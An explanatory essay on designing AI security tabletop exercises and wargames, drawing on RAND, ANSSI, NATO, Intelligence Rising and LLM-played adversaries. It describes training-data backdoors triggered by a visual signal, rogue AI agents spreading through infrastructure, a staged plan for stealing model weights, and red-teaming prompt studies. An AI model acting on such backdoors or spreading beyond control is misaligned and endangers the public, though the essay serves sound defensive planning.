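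NeuralForge and its clients are fictional. In the story, someone has tampered with the training data of two NeuralForge products so that each misbehaves when it encounters a particular signal. Attackers use the flaw in one product, Alfred, to steal confidential files from a trading company, NovaTrade Capital, and then demand money. The other product is a camera system at Northgate International Airport. An attacker, supposedly backed by a state, pays people to hold up a symbol in front of the cameras, which causes the system to falsely detect armed people and order an evacuation. The players learn about the tampering only in the last of twelve injects, which cover six days of the story and arrive between 2:40 and 4:40 p.m., about one every eleven minutes.

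On the third day of the scenario, several NovaTrade employees receive an email demanding payment to keep the stolen data offline. Moderators ask only what the players' organisations would do first. The further prompts in the file cover checking the claim, containing the break-in and preserving evidence, but not whether to pay, so the demand doesn't force a hard decision. The attackers then publish some of the data whatever the players have said. A stronger version would set a deadline and make one player answer yes or no. The data could still appear online after either answer, since attackers who have been paid may publish anyway.

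The airport injects have a better plot. On the fifth day the airport tells the press that it doesn't use Alfred, which is true but misleading. NeuralForge has already announced a review of all its other products, so an alert player could ask whether the airport should trust its cameras until the review is over. Then the camera team reports an unusual number of false alarms. Nobody in the story knows the cause yet, but the moderators ask how monitoring would adapt to "a confirmed attack", which reveals it. In the file, the false alarms occur at 4:30 p.m. on the sixth day and the evacuation that follows them occurs at 12:30 a.m. the same day, probably because somebody confused morning with afternoon. Players reconstructing an attack rely on the times, so an error like this can send them after a clue that doesn't exist.

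The final inject explains both attacks in full. By then the players have nothing left to decide about the crisis, so it works better as the start of the closing discussion. Even with this explanation, the file leaves unclear whether the people extorting money from NovaTrade and the supposed state agents at the airport belong to the same operation. A moderator would have to guess, which a one-page profile would have prevented.

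ANSSI's stated aims were to spread good practice and get AI and security specialists talking to one another. Open questions suit those aims, but a developer that wants to find out who can switch off a model needs narrower questions.

Lucas also asked whether an AI security incident differs from an ordinary one. Designers can check this by replacing "AI" with "software" in each inject and seeing whether the decision changes. Most of the NovaTrade story would be unaffected, since stolen emails and a ransom demand raise much the same problems however the thief got in. The airport story would change because the fault in its cameras came from their training data, so engineers looking for an error in the program might not find one.

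### Robot Insurgency and the problem of the culprit

RAND's exercises on advanced AI use a format called the Day After, in which players respond to a crisis as it worsens. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts that researchers there used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons before they applied it to information warfare. In the current version, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours with no preparation. They play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis and takes their questions, and then they agree on what to recommend. In the second turn, the expert returns with worse or unexpected news and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first decisions with hindsight.

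The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the script does not mention is the same as today. The briefing can be short because the players already know who America's allies are and how its government works.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over driverless vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

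All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about the culprit, because each suspect called for a different response. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the response would require a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a runaway AI, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Players saw that they could not do all of this at once. A government sending its navy towards Taiwan will struggle to persuade Beijing to open its networks to a joint effort.

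All the groups received the same facts, so the evidence comes from what players said they would do about each suspect. That evidence would be stronger if RAND had told some groups that the clues pointed to China and others that they pointed to an AI, then compared their recommendations. Still, the conflict between the responses is clear from their content, however many people noticed it.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They said that uncertainty about further attacks, which worried them, would push them towards more aggressive action. An inject that hints at a second attack is therefore a simple way to pressure a cautious group.

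In the second turn the players learned who the attacker was but not what it wanted, and the AI did not communicate with them. They wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. A silent adversary is easy to write because nobody has to compose its messages. But players will spend time guessing at its motives, and if the storyline contains no motive, the moderator can't tell them whether their guesses are getting closer.

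Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through the aftermath of a possible catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Attributing an attack is more awkward for a developer than for a government, because the attack could have come from the developer's own model.

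Larkfield could use the same structure. In the first turn, the servers that hold the weights are sending data to an unknown address. If Sorvia is responsible, the government may ask Larkfield to leave the intruder alone for a day so that investigators can watch. If an employee is responsible, the managers need a lawyer and should tell as few colleagues as possible. If one of Larkfield's own models is responsible, they should stop it at once and avoid discussing their plans on any system it can read. The managers would have to choose a response before they knew which of the three was responsible. In every case, it would help to first save a copy of the logs where none of the suspects could reach it.

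### Other ways to script an enemy

The adversary in RAND's Societal Warfare scenario works through other people's anger, which makes it harder to identify than the single culprit players could look for in Robot Insurgency. China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI, and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran this scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials, academics, law students and its own researchers as players. The players struggled to attribute events in time to respond because they couldn't easily distinguish protest from foreign influence, or a computer intrusion from preparation for a physical attack.

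Players also concluded that the campaign's messages worked because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies, whether or not the messages were convincing. This may well be true of real campaigns, but the games are weak evidence for it. RAND had based the Chinese campaign on existing grievances and had decided that it would lead to violence, so the players were largely describing the script.

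For a company that owns data centres, Societal Warfare suggests a useful kind of inject, in which hostile and legitimate activity look alike. Suppose two hundred people are protesting outside Larkfield's data centre and one of them is photographing the power lines. If security staff treat the whole crowd as foreign agents, they will make the company more unpopular, which is what the adversary wants.

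The European version of the format gives the criminals a smaller role. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly funded and promoted an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

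The scenario needed hardly any profile of the criminals because most of the difficulty came from FlowGPT's developer. Ministers could not act against the company without admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. They also had no independent way to assess the model's risks, so they relied on the company's account. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A developer could run the same script with its own managers as the players, using the ministers' demands for information as injects and having the managers decide what to hand over.

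Viral Uplift, which RAND ran ten times with 119 participants, starts with an accident instead of an attack. An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups that might misuse them, a choice that rarely arises when a script names one culprit at the start. Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, has no attack. China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at any intellectual task) within twelve months. An American company then claims to have built one already and asks the US government for support.

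### What a fixed script gains and loses

Scripts are easy to repeat. Girven, writing about the series for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That is about 27 hours per run, equivalent to thirteen people playing for two hours each. A team that had to recruit and brief experts on China for every run could hardly have kept up that pace.

But a script alone doesn't make groups comparable. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. Nine of the twelve players in the third group were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former officials. If those two groups had made different recommendations, nobody could have said whether experience, the revised script or chance was responsible. A developer can compare its own teams more reliably by keeping the script the same and giving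 each team the same mix of jobs.

The main drawback of a scripted adversary is that it doesn't react, so players who think of a deception can't learn whether it would have worked. They also have no reason to anticipate its next move, which is most of the difficulty of facing a real opponent. By contrast, in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise for members of Congress, an AI agent played Beijing and adapted to the players' moves.

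A fixed script also makes it easy for players to ask for everything. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted faster ways to analyse AI models, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing a runaway AI. Players didn't have to choose between these sensible-sounding measures, and no adversary found a way round any of them. The list therefore shows what players thought was missing, but it is weak evidence of what would have helped most.

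In addition, the second turn arrives whatever the players did in the first. How much this matters depends on what the second turn contains.

| Scenario | What happens later in the script | Could the players' early decisions have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Investigators identify AI agents, which are spreading worldwide | They might have slowed the spread, but the culprit would be the same |
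| Societal Warfare | China's campaign escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure | Quite possibly, by guarding the sites or deterring China |
| FlowGPT exercises | A competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model | Hardly at all |
| Two Moonshots | An American company claims to have built artificial general intelligence | Probably not in the time available |

The second turn of the FlowGPT exercises works best. A minister who spent the first turn forcing FlowGPT's developer to add safeguards may be annoyed when a rival makes the effort pointless, but can't call it unfair, because pressure on one company doesn't bind another. The second turn of Societal Warfare is easier to resent, because players who put guards on every data centre will reasonably ask why the guards didn't stop the attacks. Designers who can prepare only one version of the second turn should build it around something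 the players could not have prevented, or news of something that has already happened.

### How far branches help

A branch lets the players' answer determine what comes next. Branches are simple to add, but the number of injects grows quickly. If each inject has two possible answers and each answer leads to its own continuation, a script with *n* steps needs 2ⁿ − 1 injects. The story in the French exercise has twelve steps, so a fully branching version would need 4,095 injects.

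Designers avoid this by bringing the branches back together. Each inject after the first has two versions, and the moderator picks one based on the players' most recent answer, so twelve steps need only 23 injects. But earlier answers then stop affecting the story. If the managers question the engineer on day 1, the inject on day 5 can reflect it, but by day 9 their questioning has no effect unless the moderator also keeps a short list of facts that carry over, such as whether the engineer has confessed and how much of the model the Office has copied. One person can track at most about five or six facts while leading a discussion.

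Branches also make teams harder to compare. Two branching decisions create four paths, and dividing six teams among them leaves one or two on each. Organisers who want to compare teams should put the decisions they care about most before the first branch, while every team still has the same information.

Designers can also change the scenario between runs instead of branching within one. For later runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND has considered giving players the means to attribute the attack quickly, or making infrastructure better protected. If similar groups then made better decisions, this would be some evidence that the new capability was worth having. This approach takes more sessions than branching within a single run, but each session stays simple, and the moderator doesn't have to follow a diagram.

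Branches can let the adversary react during a run, but only to moves the designers expected. Larkfield's designers can use the Office's limit on risk to write in advance what the Office does after a visible security check, and a good profile will supply several more such reactions. The expected moves may cover most teams, since people in the same company tend to have read the same emergency plan.

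Suppose, however, that one team leaves a fake copy of the weights where the engineer will find it. The script has no branch for this, though it may be the best idea anyone has that day. The moderator can say that the Office isn't fooled and return to the script, which teaches the managers not to try such ideas again. Or the moderator can reread the profile and work out what the Office's officers would do with a model that doesn't work. From then on, the moderator is playing the Office while also trying to run the exercise.

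## Human adversary cells and the judging of their moves

A moderator who has to invent the Office's reply to a fake copy of the weights while leading a discussion will probably do one of the two jobs badly. A game with a red cell gives the jobs to different people, and Larkfield chose this format for its two-day exercise.

### One round, from briefing to news

The Office makes its attempt in the sixth round, when its limit on risk rises. At the start of the round, someone from the white cell privately tells the red players what the Office would have learned since the previous round. They learn that the audit that worried the Office has ended, that the engineer it recruited still has his job and his debts, and that the Office's director wants to know when the president will get his model. If Larkfield's managers have tightened the rules for suppliers, the red players are told only if the supplier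 or the engineer would have heard about it.

The players then have about forty minutes to plan. They compare routes into the company and check each one against the Office's profile. Someone should argue for doing nothing, since a real service might wait. The group puts the chance of exposure at one in four, which is now within the limit, so it decides to act and writes its move on a sheet.

| Part of the move sheet | What the Office's players write |
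|---|---|
| Action | Copy the weights out of Larkfield through the supplier, with the engineer's help |
| Stages | Get into the supplier's account; reach the storage system from it; move the whole file out |
| Cost | $2 million and thirty of the technical staff |
| Facts it relies on, and their source | The supplier works at night (the engineer). All the weights are in one data centre (old building plans). |
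| What Larkfield might notice | Activity at odd hours, more outgoing traffic |
| Chance of exposure | One in four |
| If it goes wrong | Withdraw and abandon the engineer |
| Why now | The audit is over and the director's deadline is close |

Listing the stages on the sheet, instead of only "steal the weights", gives the white cell something to judge: how likely each stage is and what evidence it would leave. The last row takes a minute to fill in, and the red cell will need it to explain its moves afterwards.

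The white cell waits until it has the managers' decisions for the round, so that neither side can react to a move it shouldn't know about. It then checks that the Office has the resources for the attempt, estimates the chance of success and rolls dice. The sheet contains a mistake, since Larkfield has two data centres. The white cell uses the correct number in its estimate and doesn't correct the red players.

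Finally, the white cell writes two messages, one for the Office and one for the managers. It tells the Office what its officers would see, perhaps that a file has arrived and looks complete. It tells the managers what their staff and equipment would have picked up, such as a supplier's account in use at three in the morning. If the attempt failed early, the managers may hear nothing. The white cell should also give them some ordinary news, like a broken cooling pump or a resignation, because managers who hear only about suspicious events will treat every message as a clue.

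### Who sits in the red cell

Five people would be enough for Larkfield: a leader, a former intelligence officer, an engineer who knows how AI companies store large files, an investigator who has dealt with bribed or blackmailed employees, and a note-taker. A cell of two can play the Office, but two people tend to settle on the first plan they both like. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises putting a facilitator in every separate room, and one or two analysts with each team if the game is meant for analysis. In a small game one person can fill several of these roles, so Larkfield's note-taker could also serve as facilitator and analyst. The red leader should never help judge the red cell's moves.

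The company's own security engineers are an obvious choice for the adversary cell but not a very good one. They know the real defences, so they will struggle to play an attacker who doesn't. They also have to work with the blue players after the exercise, so an engineer might go easy on his manager. Or he might press an attack through a weakness he has long been asking the company to fix. The engineers will be more useful as advisers to the white cell, which needs to know how the systems really work.

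The red cell can start work before the exercise. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that red cells can draft the adversary's plans and estimate how it may react, and NATO's handbook suggests that they help with the scenario. From the first round, the red and blue players need separate rooms and should send all messages through the white cell. They also need to avoid discussing the game at lunch, which is harder to keep up over two days than the other rules.

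### What playing the enemy demands

Sullivan (2024), a civilian intelligence officer with the US Army, played in twelve wargames over five years and led the enemy side in nine. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, he argues that a Red commander must know an adversary's equipment and doctrine and turn that knowledge into a campaign the adversary might actually fight. The commander must also understand Blue, sometimes as well as Blue understands itself.

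One of his examples shows why. An American invasion fleet crosses an ocean to retake lost ground, and Red aims mainly at the amphibious ships, which can put troops ashore on a beach. The transports survive but can unload only in a working port. Red doesn't need to sink the whole fleet because it knows which ships the others depend on. An attacker with similar knowledge of an AI developer might ignore the best-guarded servers and concentrate on the only two people who can restore a backup.

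Red players also get far more practice than their opponents. Sullivan calls this "reps and sets", as in weight training. He and his colleagues fight the same possible wars repeatedly, while many Blue players are trying their war plans for the first time. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that in another game, a red team that had studied the United States for twenty years "just ran rings around us".

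During one game, observers from the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked Sullivan how much better he was than the real enemy would be. He answered that his team was probably better, because it understood Blue as well as Red, and that he could have taken over as Blue commander right then. The observers seemed satisfied, but Sullivan says the question has stayed with him. It should worry anyone who reads the results, because a win for his team reflects its practice as well as the strength of the country it plays. If Larkfield hired the same red cell every year, by the fourth year the cell would know which manager panics, while the adversary it plays, the Office, would be making its first attempt.

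Some of the advantage is realistic, since real adversaries study their targets too. Sullivan reports that the Chinese navy set up a permanent team to play the Americans after one of its admirals complained that the two sides in its games "were like twins". A developer can keep an experienced red cell and ask it to note on the move sheet whenever it uses something it learned in an earlier game. Sullivan suggests letting Blue play more often, which is a better solution if the managers have the time.

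Sullivan considers it very important for the Red commander to explain Red's reasoning, and writes that one who can't do this tactfully and with good humour can ruin the game. At Larkfield, the managers know that the audit in the third round found nothing, but only the red cell can tell them that it stopped the Office. Without that explanation, they might well cancel the next audit. Explaining also tests the red cell. If its leader attacked on a certain day only because the exercise was about to end, the managers should give that attack less weight.

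Blue has to be willing to listen to Red. Sullivan, drawing on the writer Micah Zenko, says this requires Blue to accept that it may have a weakness Red can find, recruit the best Red players it can, and let them report truthfully. In August 1941, researchers at Japan's Total War Research Institute told the prime minister that Japan might win a few early battles against the United States but would lose the war. Most of the ministers who took part in a further game agreed, and Japan's leaders ignored them. By contrast, US Army Pacific built the results of a 2023 wargame into its real exercises. Before play begins, a company's directors could promise to answer each of the red cell's findings in writing.

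### How a briefing steers the people who receive it

A red cell tends to focus on what its briefing emphasizes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured a similar effect in red teaming that prompts a model for harmful answers. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some only asked testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories.

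The experiment used five real sets of instructions written for people. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had worked.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
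|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad type of harm / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). The main patterns held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the large sample suggests, because those features came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that these other differences could explain part of the effect.

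None of these percentages transfers to a human red cell, because no people took part in the experiment and some of the effects probably depend on how language models behave. Feffer and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a definition of harm may trigger a model's refusal, whereas the wording of an intruder's orders doesn't affect whether he can get into a company's servers. A red cell also has hours to argue about its briefing and can ask the white cell what a sentence means.

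The general warning still applies. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions largely decide which risks an exercise covers, so the instructions may partly explain why it finds few problems of one kind. If Larkfield's briefing talks only about computers and the red cell never approaches an employee, the managers have learned nothing about the risk of bribery. They should keep the briefing with the results so that later readers can see this limit.

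Examples helped the model, but whether they help people is unknown. An example of a past theft might give a red cell ideas or fix everyone's attention on the same route. Larkfield could easily test this by giving two groups the Office's profile, adding an example to one group's copy, and asking each group to list ten ways in before play begins.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers sometimes have to restrain a red cell for the sake of the exercise. NATO's handbook allows this, and the opposing side may work partly or entirely under the game director. The handbook also allows organisers to restrain the friendly side instead, to study the enemy. The best-known dispute over such limits concerns an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002.

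The encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* calls the exercise the most expensive wargame in American military history, at $250 million. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted the United States, as Blue, against Red, an invented state in the Persian Gulf. The command running the exercise wanted to test new ways of fighting that relied on networks and better information. Sean Naylor's report for the Army Times, reprinted in part in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), counts 13,500 participants at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live forces. General William Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters beforehand that Red would be free to win.

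Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red. In a report quoted by the newsletter Spoils of War, he summed up his method as "In command and out of control". His subordinates knew what he wanted and acted without waiting for orders, and motorcycle couriers carried messages that Blue might have intercepted if they had been sent by radio. When Blue issued an ultimatum, Red struck first. According to the National Security Archive (2024), it attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes. Notes to an episode of the podcast The Tenth Man list the losses as an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships.

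The organisers then restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper said that they went on to direct Red's play, ordering it to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, not to attack aircraft carrying Blue's troops, and to reveal where some of its units were. He gave up command of Red partway through and told the Army Times that the exercise "was almost entirely scripted".

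Senior officers defended the decisions. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a force killed on the first day would learn more if it were revived than if it sat idle for the next thirteen. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. He said that Red had been free in some parts and constrained in others so that both the experiment and the live training could go ahead. The live training did depend on the fleet, because thousands of troops were waiting at the live sites and could not have landed if it had stayed sunk.

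Pace was right about the restart. Organisers can record one side's early defeat as a result, reset the board and use the remaining days to study something else. But his defence doesn't justify what followed if the exercise was still meant to test the new concepts. Landing troops against an enemy who isn't allowed to shoot at them is good practice in landing troops, but it gives no evidence that they would survive. The command's own after-action report, as The Tenth Man quotes it, says Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* also reports that the command acknowledged constraining free play to secure a Blue win, so the command and its critics hardly disagree on this central fact.

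Most of the commentary supports Van Riper. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the exercise corrupted, and Sullivan thinks the command refused to accept the flaws that Red had exposed. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, describe it as a model of how not to run a wargame and say that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had been a member of Red, so he was not neutral. The ships also sank only in a simulation. If it overestimated how many of Red's missiles would get through, sinking them would have taken longer than ten minutes. The National Security Archive cites a Washington Post article by Nate Jones, who obtained the after-action report and found that the defeat had still prompted internal warnings about low-tech attacks.

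Larkfield could easily face a small version of the same problem. If the Office has the weights by eleven on the first morning, the managers still have a day and a half of play left. The white cell should write down beforehand what it will do in that case. It could record the theft as a genuine result, tell everyone that it is restoring the earlier position, and list any new limits on the Office. The final account would then report play before and after the reset separately, and nobody would present the second part as proof that the company's defences work.

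### Free, rigid and argued rulings

In free adjudication, an expert or a small panel decides what happens. NATO's handbook calls this free Kriegsspiel, after the Prussian game. Free adjudication is quick and can handle an unexpected move, such as the managers' fake copy of the weights. But the outcome depends heavily on who the expert is, and a specialist in network intrusion may badly misjudge whether a frightened engineer would talk.

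Rigid adjudication uses rules and tables fixed in advance, often with dice. If a table gives an intruder a 40 per cent chance against a certain defence, every team faces the same odds. This makes rulings consistent, but any error in the table affects every ruling based on it. NATO's handbook warns against judging future digital warfare with tables from the industrial age, and against borrowing tables from commercial games, whose designers wanted them to be fun and fair. For thefts from AI developers, the closest equivalent is RAND's set of expert scores for methods of stealing weights.

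In matrix games, players settle moves by argument. A player says what the team does, what it hopes will happen and why it should work. Other players give reasons why it might fail. The group then agrees on a probability of success, and someone rolls dice. NATO's handbook recommends the format as fairly easy to adapt, and it brings out knowledge that no single umpire has. An engineer might point out that the storage system shuts down for maintenance on Sundays.

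Argument favours confident speakers, though, and players can't discuss a secret move openly. Larkfield's managers can't give reasons why a theft might fail without learning that the Office is attempting one. The white cell can avoid this by holding the argument in private, with one adviser speaking for the Office and another, who knows the company's systems, speaking for Larkfield.

Most games combine these methods. NATO's handbook says that, whatever the method, players and sponsors must trust the rulings, and organisers should record the reasons along with the results. Trust is easier to earn if the white cell can explain how it reached its rulings.

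### A ruling in numbers

Suppose Larkfield's white cell hears the two advisers and settles on a probability for each stage of the Office's plan. It gives the Office a 0.6 chance of getting into the supplier's account, 0.5 of reaching the storage system from there, and 0.4 of moving the whole file out. The chance that the entire attempt succeeds is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

or about one in eight. Multiplying in this way is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier stages have already worked. If the engineer's help in reaching the storage system also makes it easier to move the file, the 0.4 should already include that.

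The white cell could roll once against 0.12, but if it rolls for each stage, it learns where the attempt failed, which determines what the managers hear. Suppose that in an earlier round Larkfield had limited how much data can leave the storage system in a day, which cut the chance of success at the last stage from 0.4 to 0.1. The overall chance would fall to 0.03.

| Where the attempt ends | Without the limit on data | With the limit | What Larkfield might hear |
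|---|---|---|---|
| At the supplier's account | 0.40 | 0.40 | Nothing, or a complaint from the supplier |
| Before the storage system | 0.30 | 0.30 | Activity at odd hours |
| While the file is leaving | 0.18 | 0.27 | An alarm about an unfinished transfer |
| The Office has a full copy | 0.12 | 0.03 | Perhaps a small rise in traffic |

The two decimal places make these figures look more precise than they are. If every estimate in the original ruling were 0.1 too high, the true chance would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. If every estimate were 0.1 too low, it would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, more than three times as high. Two advisers who are guessing can easily be off by 0.1.

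The comparison between defences is a little more reliable. The limit on data divides the Office's chance by four whatever the first two figures are, because they appear in both calculations and cancel out. Larkfield can therefore be more confident that the limit helps a great deal than that the Office's chance was originally 12 per cent. The comparison still depends on the advisers' figures of 0.4 and 0.1 being roughly right.

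The number of attempts matters as well. If the Office could make four independent attempts at 0.12 each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40

With the limit on data in place, the same calculation gives about 0.11.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one would not change the white cell's estimate of the next. Four attacks on the same company are rarely independent, because they may all depend on one unknown fact. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody at Larkfield watches transfers at night. If nobody does, each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success, and if somebody does, it has none. A single attempt still succeeds with a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. But the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is only 0.3 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 0.26, because all four fail if somebody is watching.

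Attempts can also affect one another. A failure may alert the managers, who close the supplier's account and make the next attempt much harder. Or the Office may learn from the failure and do better. The white cell should therefore make a new estimate before each attempt, using everything that has happened so far.

Each roll shows only one possible outcome, whatever the estimated odds. If the Office succeeds on a roll it had one chance in eight of winning, the managers may leave convinced that their defences are hopeless, so the white cell should tell them the odds afterwards. If the directors mainly want to see how managers handle a theft, the white cell can skip the roll and rule that the theft succeeds, as long as the final account records that ruling and the estimated probability of 0.12.

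### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has provided the most experience with human rivals in games about AI. It has no separate red cell, because each team opposes the others. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version for eight players, who played leaders in the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Teams negotiated, then chose public and private actions. They also divided their AI researchers among projects and rolled one die for each unit of talent they assigned.

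In the later version, each team takes only two policy actions a turn in addition to its research, so it has to prioritize. All teams commit to their actions before they know what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together. Scores for military strength, cyber capability, political influence and money affect the rulings. A team may keep an action secret, and the facilitator then rules on it privately. Most teams aim to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Near the end, dice usually decide whether such a system is safe.

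Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Victims often found out only near the end that a rival had caught up, because they had failed to secure their systems. Governments hacked companies and bribed their employees. Theft mattered most when one bloc led in research and the other in cyber capability, which happened surprisingly often. Companies and governments could pool their defences, but an attacker who rolled well could still get through.

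Teams often lied. A company might sign a treaty promising to hold back its research until safety work caught up, then continue in secret. When governments agreed to slow down, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

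Some of these patterns are largely a result of the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that governments usually fell behind. Theft is also attractive in a game that gives each team a cyber score and allows secret actions. It may be just as attractive in reality, but the games can't show how often it would succeed, because success in the games depended on scores the designers invented and on the facilitators' judgement.

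The refusal to delay is more interesting because many of the players already worried about AI safety and often argued for it during play. But they knew the game was about to end. A player who gives up the win on the final turn gets nothing in return, whereas a real company would still be in business the following year.

The findings have other limits. The same three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators ruled differently on some questions, such as how a government might nationalise a company, and that they shared their experiences with one another, so their impressions were not independent. The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and only four of the games were for AI companies. Many players were more comfortable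 playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, so the games are poor evidence of how any particular government would behave.

Larkfield could still copy several of the methods. The facilitators found that players were more creative and less distracted when they met in person, which is a good reason to put the red cell in one room instead of on a video call. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. A red cell that followed this advice would usually play plausibly but occasionally surprise the managers.

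The early version also ended with a discussion in which the facilitator revealed everything that had been secret, and players wrote down any rulings they disagreed with. At Larkfield, the storage system's manager might read the white cell's notes and object that the Office's chance of moving the file was closer to 0.2 than 0.4. If his reasons are good, the white cell can lower its estimate for the whole attempt from 0.12 to 0.06 before anyone uses it to set next year's security budget.

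## Language models as adversary players

Larkfield's red cell takes five people away from other work for two days. A language model could play the Office instead, and play it again the next morning with no memory of the first game. In this kind of exercise, the model only states the adversary's actions and the white cell rules on them, whereas an AI agent in a live exercise would attack a real network.

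### From profile to player

A language model writes text in reply to a prompt and retains nothing from one request to the next. A program therefore has to give the model everything the adversary should know each turn.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program for running wargames with language models as players. In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, built the program. On each player's turn, Snow Globe sends a model the history of the game and a written persona, and asks what the player does in response. Another model, called the control, combines the players' plans into an account of what happened. If prompted for unexpected consequences, the control also invents events that no player ordered, as the "nature" group did in RAND's games. People can take any of these roles, so a company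 could have a model play against its own managers, with a person as the control.

Organisers can give each model a separate, incomplete history, so that it can't use a private fact nobody has sent it. This solves a problem with human red cells, where a security engineer playing the Office can't forget that Larkfield has two data centres.

The persona can be one sentence or a full adversary profile. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, and gave each leader a biography, character traits, a tolerance for risk and an imperfect assessment of the opponent. The prompt also listed what the opponent had announced and then done in each of the last five turns, and included a longer record of serious betrayals, whose importance faded by about 15 per cent a turn. For the Office, Larkfield could send the last two rounds in full, with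 a short list of facts that carry over, such as how much money remains and whether the engineer is still cooperating.

A required output format makes a model's replies usable. Payne's models first assessed the situation, then forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Larkfield could have the model fill in the move sheet its human red cell uses.

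Designers can give the model a fixed menu of actions or let it write its own. Payne offered 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and hid their numerical values so that the models had to judge severity from the descriptions. Snow Globe accepts any action described in plain prose. A menu makes runs easy to compare but rules out moves the designers didn't anticipate, while free text lets the Office hire people it can't afford. One compromise is to allow free text and have an ordinary program subtract each move's cost from the budget.

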